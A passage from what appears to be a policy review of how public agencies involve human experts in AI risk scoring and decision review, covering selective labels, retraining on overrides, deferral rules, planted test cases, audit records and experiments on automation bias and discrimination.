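4. They repeat the cycle until the budget runs out or the accuracy is acceptable.

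Labelling an online comment takes seconds, but a label for a lorry can require a roadside inspection. Andersen and Maalej note that labelling is also tedious.

In the pattern called Trick the Model, experts look for errors the model makes with high confidence instead of uncertain cases. They invent a case or alter a real one, compare the prediction with what they know, and repeat this until they find a mistake. The Dutch model, for example, tended to rate older companies as safer and missed a violation by a vehicle whose owner had been in business for 27 years. An inspector could take the record of a known offender, raise the company's age and see whether the score fell too far. The developers would then collect or create training cases to correct the fault. The pattern works only where experts suspect a weakness.

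A third arrangement combines two patterns, Thumbs Up or Down and Continuous Learning. Officials confirm or correct predictions during their ordinary work, the software stores their responses as labels, and the developers retrain the model at regular intervals. Collecting labels this way takes the least extra work because officials are reviewing the cases anyway. But they label only the cases that reach them, and their responses are not always correct.

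### Cases that nobody checks

Suppose an inspectorate's model flags none of the 2,000 businesses in a group, although 100 of them are breaking the rules. Inspectors who visit only flagged businesses will never find those 100. The inspectorate's success rate will not reveal the problem either, because it covers only flagged businesses, which are all outside the group. When the developers retrain the model, they will have no new outcomes from the group. If they count uninspected businesses as compliant, the new model will rate the group as even safer.

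This is the selective labels problem. Suppose inspectors also visit a random 5% of the group. In those 100 visits, they can expect to find about five violations, and the chance of finding none is only about 0.5%. Five out of 100 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, but it shows that the group needs attention. If inspectors checked only 1%, or 20 visits, they would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no violations.

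Active learning that selects the cases with the least certain predictions would not solve this problem, because the model predicts with high confidence that these businesses are compliant. Refitting can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a decision-maker observes outcomes only for accepted cases, all of which turn out well. Refitting on those cases alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed.

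The observed rate of bad outcomes can be far from the true rate even when an agency checks most of its cases. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (2026), 82% of cases belong to a group in which nothing goes wrong, and the decision-maker observes 95% of them. The other 18% all go wrong, but the decision-maker observes only 4% of those. Bad outcomes therefore make up 18% of all cases but less than 1% of observed cases.

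*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a study of job advertisements in which an AI system labelled each posting. About 95% of the positive labels were right, so checking only the flagged postings would have been reassuring. But the study's main estimate was nearly 40% too low, mostly because the system had missed postings it should have flagged.

Random checks use visits that could have gone to flagged businesses. In the example, 95 of the 100 visits would be to businesses that had done nothing wrong. If half of all flagged businesses were in violation, 100 visits to them would have found about 50 violations instead of five. As a compromise, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes selecting insurance claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. A group with predictions close to zero would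 still receive almost no checks, so an agency worried about blind spots should also set a minimum share of checks for every group.

The developers must then weight the results. Suppose the agency also inspects 500 flagged businesses elsewhere and finds 250 violations. Adding the two sets of visits gives 255 violations in 600 inspections, or 42.5%. But each randomly chosen business stands for 20 in its group. Counting each one 20 times gives 350 violations among 2,500 businesses, or 14%, which is the true rate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores determine which cases people audit, estimates that ignore this can stay wrong no matter how many cases are audited.

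Statistical adjustment cannot always replace random checks, because inspectors may choose businesses for reasons missing from the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then yield only a range of possible answers. To get a single figure, it assumes that selection depends only on recorded facts and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. The group of 2,000 businesses does not meet the second condition until random checks begin.

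In child protection, a random check could mean investigating a family that nobody has reason to suspect. A less intrusive check would have a second screener reread a random sample of reports that the agency had set aside, though the screener would learn only what was in the file. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point to another option where agencies assign cases to officials at random. Some officials are stricter than others, so the investigations they order can show what happens in the kind of case that more lenient colleagues would have closed.

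### Retraining on overrides

Using overrides as training labels can bias a model. Developers who lack data on outcomes may do this, counting an accepted flag as correct and an overridden flag as wrong. Suppose a model flags 1,000 child-abuse reports in each of two districts, and 400 of the flags in each district are right. Supervisors dismiss 20% of the flags in the north and 40% in the south, without regard to the merits of each case. The new training data will contain 800 reports labelled high-risk from the north and 600 from the south. A model retrained on these labels will rate flagged reports from the north as a third more likely to be high-risk, although the true rates are identical.

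Supervisors may then override the new model less often, because it has learned their preferences. A manager who monitors the override rate would see an apparent improvement. But the agency is less likely to investigate reports from the south that the model no longer flags, so it sees fewer of the outcomes that could have exposed the mistake.

The accepted flags are also a problem. In the north, supervisors accepted 320 of the right flags and 480 of the wrong ones, so 60% of the "high-risk" labels are false. The share is the same in the south. This kind of retraining counts an accepted flag as confirmed even if the supervisor never read the report, so the model is trained on its own errors as if they were correct.

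Andersen and Maalej warn that people make labelling errors too. Another of their patterns, Crowd Agreement, has several people label the same case independently, which reduces individual errors but not biases that all the labellers share. A better source of labels is a random sample of both accepted and overridden cases, which a second expert judges without seeing the score or the first decision. Where the agency can later observe a case's outcome, that outcome should replace the expert's judgment.

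Overrides are still useful clues, like the complaints that led Allegheny County to drop its repeat-call outcome. If the developers had instead relabelled the custody-dispute reports as low-risk, the model might have learned to discount repeated calls in general, including calls about children in danger.

### One-off consultation and continuous involvement

*Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop with five of the Estonian fund's employees, who talked through their working day, listed their problems with OTT and designed new screens on paper. They said that they could not explain OTT's predictions to clients or add information about a client. They also wanted to improve its future suggestions by giving it feedback based on their own knowledge, but the workshop could only identify this need, not build the mechanism. Some employees left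 with a better understanding of the tool, and one expected to use it more.

According to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026), counsellors did not help develop the first version of the fund's model, which led to mistrust and uneven use, with newer staff more likely to use it than experienced colleagues. The fund involved counsellors in the next version from the start, using interviews and feedback loops to shape the design. OTT2 updates its predictions as a person's circumstances change, but the model itself changes only when developers retrain it, which they do periodically. Staff can therefore examine a stable model, although any error in it will remain until the next retraining.

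*Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a participatory design study with social-service practitioners, drew on an 18-month working relationship with one agency. A relationship that long gives researchers time to return with a revised design, but it does not in itself give experts any power over the result, because the agency still decides what to adopt.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examine that limit by analysing 22 documents about Allegheny's screening tool, a Detroit police surveillance programme and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. They argue that agencies record participation in forms they can process, such as attendance counts and coded comments, which can accommodate a request to change a screen but not a demand not to deploy the system. They conclude that agencies usually document what communities tell them and then deploy their systems largely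 unchanged. Oakland was a partial exception because residents had the support of a legal mechanism. Pandey and Saxena also cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects only consulted people.

Pandey and Saxena's evidence concerns communities more than staff, and official documents may omit informal discussions that changed a design. Allegheny's screeners got the county to change its model, but they were helping to improve a tool that the county had already decided to use. A feedback form is not enough for experts who conclude that an agency should withdraw a system. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, an early participatory design project in which trade unions backed a legal agreement on workers' participation.

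None of these studies measured whether expert involvement in design left the public better off. Hoogland measured precision and confidence, Leets measured predictive performance, and Weitz and colleagues recorded what staff thought. None compared a model built with experts against an otherwise similar one built without them. Researchers did run a randomised trial of a Colorado child-welfare tool that had some worker input, but they tested the tool as a whole rather than the effect of that input.

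Estonia may soon have evidence about how OTT2 affects job seekers. Under a pilot planned to start in April 2026, the roughly 20% of new job seekers with the lowest predicted risk will no longer have to attend counselling, so that counsellors can spend more time with others. The OECD reports an expected accuracy of over 98%, but the model's records come largely from a period when such people did receive counselling, and some may have found work quickly because of it. To find out, the fund would need to keep counselling a random share of the low-risk group and compare how long they and the uncounselled job seekers in that group stay unemployed.

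## Involving experts in each decision

A finished model still makes errors, and officials encounter them one case at a time. There are at least seven ways to arrange decision review, each meant to address a different fault.

| Arrangement | Fault it targets | Extra staff time | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges first, then sees the score | Anchoring on the score | A second look at every case | Experts abandon correct first judgments |
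| Default, with recorded reasons for overrides | Arbitrary departures | A note for each override | Accepting becomes the easier choice |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | Reviewers spread too thinly | Only the cases passed on | Confident errors never reach a person |
| Short list of answers | Fixing on one suggestion | Reading several options | The right answer is not on the list |
| Explanations and thinking prompts | Accepting without thought | Reading or answering them | Explanations persuade even when wrong |
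| Second reviewer or team | One person's slips and biases | Up to double | Reviewers share blind spots |
| Planted test cases | Falling vigilance | Work on invented cases | Plants differ from real errors |

### Judging before seeing the score

The expert reads the file and records a decision before seeing the score, then confirms or changes that decision. This order is meant to stop the score from pulling the expert's judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring. Allegheny County uses a partial version, in which screeners enter their own risk and safety ratings before running the tool.

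When people see AI output seems to affect how much it influences them. In a consumer experiment, *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary moved people's ratings more when they read it before customers' reviews than when they read it afterwards. An earlier pair of experiments on legal cases, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that people who judged testimony before seeing wrong AI support were more accurate than people who judged it afterwards. This shows that wrong support made judgments less accurate, but not that judging first protects a person's final judgment.

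Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that protection directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, and half answered first and could then revise their answer. Everyone heard the same ten recordings in each of four blocks, while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and then zero.

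In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, while those who judged first were right only 52% of the time. The second group's initial answers had stayed about as accurate as before, so on balance they were replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the AI's decline without being prompted. The malfunction was extreme, and in the last block the pictures no longer matched the sounds. The result may therefore not carry over to a risk model that degrades slowly, although a slow decline should be harder to notice.

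*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a more favourable result from a radiography test in which participants also judged first. After they saw the AI's feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. People who judge first are evidently still influenced by good advice and, to a lesser extent, by bad advice.

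### Defaults and written reasons

Under Allegheny's high-risk and low-risk protocols, the software fills in a decision and a supervisor can change it. Many agencies also require a written reason for the change. This discourages arbitrary overrides and gives managers a record to audit, but it makes changing the decision more work than accepting it, and a tired official can avoid that work by accepting the default.

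*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for a reason for agreement as well, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This recommendation isn't based on a test. Writing a note on every case would take hotline staff a lot of time, so an agency might require reasons for agreement only in a random sample of cases.

Experts also need to be able to use their right to override in practice. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and counsellors could formally change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so the algorithm's result was effectively final in those offices.

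Officials may also correct an AI's lenient errors more readily than its harsh ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. The page listed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up 22% further from the fair mark than those who believed a colleague had. When the mark was too lenient, this belief made no significant difference. If caseworkers behave similarly, they could let a wrong default to refuse a benefit stand more often than a wrong default to pay it.

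### Deferring uncertain cases

Deferral saves staff time by sending people only some of the cases. Andersen and Maalej list it among their design patterns as "Active Moderation", in which the software decides the cases it is confident about and a person decides the rest. They warn that it can't catch every error and that near-perfect accuracy would require a great deal of manual work.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, set out the standard rule with unequal error costs and fallible reviewers. An agency should pass a case to a person when the person's expected error cost plus the cost of the review is below the model's expected error cost:

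r·c > v + (1 − a)·(p·m + (1 − p)·w)

On the left, r is the chance that the model's recommendation is wrong and c is the cost of that error. On the right, v is the cost of a review, a is the reviewer's accuracy, and p is the chance of a problem case. m is the cost of missing a problem, and w is the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a benefits agency loses €1,000 when it pays an invalid claim and does €300 of harm when it holds up a valid one. A review costs €40, and reviewers are right 90% of the time. The model estimates a 20% chance that a claim is invalid and recommends paying it.

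- Following the model has an expected cost of 0.2 × €1,000 = €200.
- A review has an expected cost of €40 + 0.1 × (0.2 × €1,000 + 0.8 × €300) = €84.

The agency should therefore pass this claim to a person. If a claim has a 5% chance of being invalid, the expected cost is €50 for following the model and about €74 for a review, so the agency should pay the claim without a review. The two costs are equal when the chance is about 7.5%. The choice also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If reviewers were right only 60% of the time, reviewing the first claim would have an expected cost of €216, and the agency would do better to follow the model.

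The agency doesn't know r and p, so it uses the model's estimates. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears, and the model gives these claims a 1% chance of being invalid when the true figure is 40%. Based on the model's estimate, the expected cost is €10 for following the model and about €71 for a review, so the agency pays the claim without a review. The true expected costs are €400 and €98, so the agency loses about €300 per claim on average by skipping the review. The fault that makes the model wrong also makes it confident, so these claims never reach the reviewers who might have caught the error.

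Yu and colleagues found this pattern with a model that predicted when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. On the river it was built for, the model was right 93% of the time, and referring its low-confidence days to experts worked well. At ten other river stations, the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the same confidence rule referred only 8% to 36% of days.

Their alternative was to send reviewers any case that looked unlike the training data. At the ten new stations this meant every case, which is safe only if the agency has enough good reviewers. This method would also miss claims that look familiar but have become invalid because the law changed. The random checks described in the previous section can find these errors.

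The river study used simulated reviewers whose accuracy did not depend on how hard a case was. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time still lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Review helps only if people are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive, and real caseworkers may find those cases difficult too.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared how well a language model, GPT-5-mini, and people recruited online answered questions about facts, long texts and deception. Using confidence scores to choose between the model's answers and the people's raised accuracy to 69.3%, from 68.9% for the model alone. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have raised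 accuracy to about 78%. The confidence scores could not identify those questions, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Limited staff complicate the rule further. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of deferral as changing with the length of the queue. A review that costs €40 on a quiet day costs more when it delays fifty other claims. Yu and colleagues prove that when review places are limited, it is best to refer to experts the cases with the largest expected saving, which is €116 for the claim in the example.

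Withholding some recommendations may also change how officials treat the ones they still get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal finance decisions, comparing an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes withheld it. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they got from the AI that sometimes withheld it, while others tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so the experiment could not show whether self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

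### Short lists, explanations and thinking prompts

A system can give the expert a short list of its two or three most likely answers instead of a single one, and the expert chooses among them or rejects them all. Xu and colleagues tested this on 191 questions on which the model had little confidence. People who saw its two best answers, each with a brief explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone. The list mostly helped people adopt good suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model's suggestions were right. Where the suggestions were wrong, it rose by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

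For a yes-or-no decision, a list with both answers rules nothing out. Short lists suit choices with many options, such as which foster family to approach or which training course to offer.

Agencies more often add an explanation to a single recommendation. The explanation should help officials tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but it can also make all recommendations more convincing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by having 240 people judge used-car prices. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

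Participants followed the advice more often when they saw the two assessments agree, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made participants follow the advice more often, which improved their accuracy because most of the advice was good. Neither seeing both assessments nor getting explanations made participants better at spotting bad advice.

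Professional knowledge gives some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants assessed tutoring with the help of an AI. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and lay participants 76%. Even with reasoning or highlighted text added, both groups did worse than people who had received no suggestions. Explanations seem to work best when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A caseworker can check "three earlier reports about this child" much more easily than a list of 126 statistical weights.

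Thinking prompts, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick acceptance of a recommendation. The software may impose a delay, ask why the recommendation could be wrong, or require users to make their own judgment first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such prompts reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users found the most effective ones frustrating. The evidence closest to government work is a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, reported in *AI Watchdog*. Three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the prompts most.

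Warning people that the AI may be wrong takes less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias, though the participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated.

### Second reviewers and teams

The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, a second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, two people judge the case separately, and neither knows the other's answer. The parallel form prevents one person's answer from influencing the other's, but it doubles the work on every case.

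The gain depends on how the agency combines the two answers. Take the expert from the earlier override example, who reviews 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones, and add a second expert with the same skill whose errors are independent:

| Rule | Errors caught | Right recommendations overturned | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Override if either expert objects | 75 | 88 | −13 |
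| Override only if both object | 25 | 2 | 23 |

Requiring both experts to object gives the most accurate decisions but finds half as many errors as relying on one expert. When a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction, the agency may prefer to act if either expert objects.

Two screeners who read the same file will often miss the same thing, so their judgments are not fully independent, which limits how many errors a vote can correct. Voting can still help. In Xu and colleagues' test, the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for individuals, although both were much less accurate than the model. The Colorado child-welfare trial, covered in a later section, has some evidence on team size.

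### Planted test cases

Airport security has long used planted cases to measure screeners' vigilance. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the practice and use it to identify weak screeners, but that some of the images look unrealistic.

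Planted cases may improve detection as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with immediate feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays without a rise in false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the planted displays. The improvement seems to have come from a belief that targets were common, not from the feedback alone.

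A benefits agency could test its reviewers by inserting invented claims with deliberately wrong scores and withdrawing them before any payment. It should also insert invented claims with correct scores, or a reviewer who overrides everything will appear perfect. The agency could then estimate h and f, the shares of wrong and right recommendations that the expert overrides, without waiting for real outcomes. The estimates need many cases, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. An agency would therefore learn more about a team than about any one member. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that if every planted error is a mistaken identity, staff will get better at finding mistaken identities and little else.

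### What a better screen can and cannot fix

Most of these tests last about an hour, while officials review cases for years. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. Because the tutors reviewed the conversations afterwards, they could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student.

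By the first workshop, six weeks in, tutors were calling the work "tedious" and "boring". They did not know whether their comments had any effect, and they disagreed about what a good answer looked like. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a fault in one conversation and a strength in another.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations, for example by length;
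- save a conversation for later;
- share a conversation with other tutors;
- read feedback on their own comments;
- send a message to the student concerned;
- see the assistant behave differently, after the researchers rewrote its instructions to reflect the tutors' comments.

Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Their self-rated mastery rose in all but one case. But they still doubted that their work mattered, because their comments had changed the assistant only once. They also still wanted a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that someone in charge has to set it.

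The study did not measure whether tutors caught more errors, and the tutors used the new screens for only about three weeks. But public agencies face the same two problems that it left unsolved. A supervisor who overrides a score and never learns what happened to the family has no more evidence than the tutors had that their input is useful. Two supervisors who disagree about how much risk is acceptable will contradict each other however the screen is designed.

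### Records that separate review from deference

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, the EDPS reports. Officers who reviewed each recommendation carefully could reach that rate if the system were rarely wrong, but so could officers who reviewed none, so the rate alone doesn't show how carefully they checked.

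An agency needs records of what officials did with a system's recommendations, because asking them how much they trust the system isn't enough. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a small study of mostly nurses. Participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. Even with records, most patterns have more than one explanation.

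| Record | Pattern that suggests deference | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by score band | As rare near the threshold as at the extremes | What reviewers know is unrelated to the score |
| Overrides by reviewer | One person almost never overrides | That person gets easier cases |
| Time per case | Acceptances take seconds, even for long files | Staff read the file before opening the score |
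| Overrides by direction | Reviewers correct only one kind of error | The agency considers the other kind less harmful |
| Outcomes after overrides | No different from accepted cases with the same score | The agency's action changed the outcome |

Score bands are useful because a well-calibrated model is least certain near the point where its recommendation changes, so a reviewer who is really judging cases should usually find more to correct there. Comparing reviewers is fair only if the agency assigns cases at random, or at least compares similar cases. Review time works better as a warning sign than as a target, since staff who know that managers count minutes can leave a file open without working on it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software testing, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, and the override rate with the machine's measured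 error rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

When a reviewer overrides a recommendation, the record should include the original recommendation, the new decision, the reviewer, the reason and the time. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes another field to show whether the reviewer refined the recommendation or replaced it. For example, a caseworker who agrees that a family needs support but changes the type has found a different fault from one who decides that the family needs no support.

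An agency needs a comparison group to judge whether the results of reviewers' overrides reflect skill or luck. Suppose reviewers override 100 recommendations to pay a claim, check those claims, and find that 15 are invalid. If the agency also checks a random 100 claims with the same scores where reviewers accepted the recommendation, and finds that 4 are invalid, the reviewers were probably picking out the right claims to check. Overrides of recommendations to check a claim are harder to assess, because the agency may never learn whether a claim released without a check was valid.

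Recording an official's judgment before they see the score lets the agency tell whether the score changed their mind, which the final decision alone does not show. This is the best argument for judging first, despite the disappointing results for accuracy. The agency can then calculate two measures from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026): how often people switch to the system's answer, and how often they keep a correct answer when the system is wrong. Asking for a first judgment in only a random tenth of cases would provide both measures with a tenth of the extra work.

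## Experiments with constructed cases

An agency can record when a score changes an official's mind, but it often cannot tell whether the change improved the decision. To address this, researchers write or choose the cases themselves, decide what advice each participant sees, and compare the results. In some experiments, they know the right answer and can make the advice right or wrong. In others, there is no right answer, and they control only whether the advice conflicts with other evidence or discriminates against a group.

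### Wrong suggestions from a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, help people apply for benefits such as SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, but do not decide claims. The experiment tested suggestions from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, rather than a risk score.

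Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-assistance rules, such as whether an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answers. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance so they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

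| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, only 3 points more than chatbots that were 80–93% accurate. A caseworker who copied every suggestion from one of the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got just 65% right. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau".

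Caseworkers also accepted suggestions that they should have rejected. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a chatbot, 73% with a right suggestion, and 20% with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. Four of these questions were easy, meaning that at least 75% of unaided caseworkers answered them correctly. On those four, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers evidently gave up an answer they would have got right on their own. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because there were so few easy questions.

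A chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still raise average accuracy. Across the 35 questions, a right suggestion added 35 points and a wrong one removed 18, so suggestions would help on balance if more than about a third of them were right. On easy questions, the chatbot must be right much more often. If caseworkers alone get 75% right, a right suggestion can add at most 25 points, while a wrong one removes about 50, so at least two-thirds of the suggestions must be right to break even. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. An agency that checked only its staff's average score could miss a drop in accuracy on questions they used to answer well.

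The caseworkers rejected good suggestions and accepted bad ones because they had trouble telling them apart. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed did not depend significantly on the chatbot's quality. Telling such caseworkers to trust a very accurate chatbot more would help, but they would also accept more of its errors.

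The results do not transfer directly to risk scores. A caseworker can look up the answer to a question about benefit rules, whereas a risk score estimates something that has not happened yet. A high score can be well founded even if the child is never harmed. The conditions also favoured the chatbot, because specialists had selected good suggestions and nobody had to work out how to phrase a question. But caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. About 37% of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check, although the results were similar without them.

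### The same advice from an algorithm or a person

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same advice. They asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

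The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to rely on the scores or the evaluations. The researchers counted how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
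| 2 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias, which they defined for this test as following an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's when the same evidence contradicts it.

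That conclusion is sound for their definition, but participants had little chance to show automation bias in this task. In the first study, 11.2% of the participants with an algorithm's score dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. That is almost as many as dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. The score seems to have had very little influence on anyone, regardless of its supposed source. About four in five participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

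The experiment also had no right answer, because participants had good reason to follow the score if they believed the claim of 95% accuracy and good reason not to if they distrusted a single number. The results therefore show whose advice people preferred, but not whether they recognised mistakes.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in their second study by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, "El Amrani". Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% for the Dutch name.

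The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. Of these, 12.9% dismissed the Moroccan-named teacher and 6.2% the Dutch-named one. Among participants who believed that an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The study was too small to establish that the source of the advice mattered, but its results don't support the researchers' initial theory that an algorithm would worsen prejudice by appearing objective.

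The pattern was reversed in the third study, where 5.0% of civil servants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. The civil servants took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought they should, particularly as the survey panel had links to the government. The study's design cannot separate these explanations or show whether any increase in alertness lasted.

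Professional judgment can similarly affect how people use advice. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) presented 124 Dutch police officers with up to three invented crimes each. For each crime, officers chose between two places to intercept fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. Earlier interviews with officers had established which place most officers would favour. After a robbery at a cash machine, for example, they expected the suspects to head for the motorway.

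Officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched this professional judgment, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale after statistical adjustment. Adding a short explanation made no significant difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. By that estimate, a difference of 0.4 points would raise the odds by only about 10%.

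Officers in the experiment by Selten and colleagues rated even the recommendations that contradicted their judgment at 4.7 to 5.0 on average, above the middle of the scale. The paper's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong. The researchers also describe the officers' greater scepticism of contradictory advice as confirmation bias, but nobody knows which place would have caught the suspects. The scepticism was justified if the officers' shared judgment was good. If it was poor, the scepticism would have kept the AI from correcting them, because experts who resist advice that contradicts their judgment will resist it even when it is right.

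### Discriminatory and fair systems

A European Commission team tested whether professionals would resist a system they knew could discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of two systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

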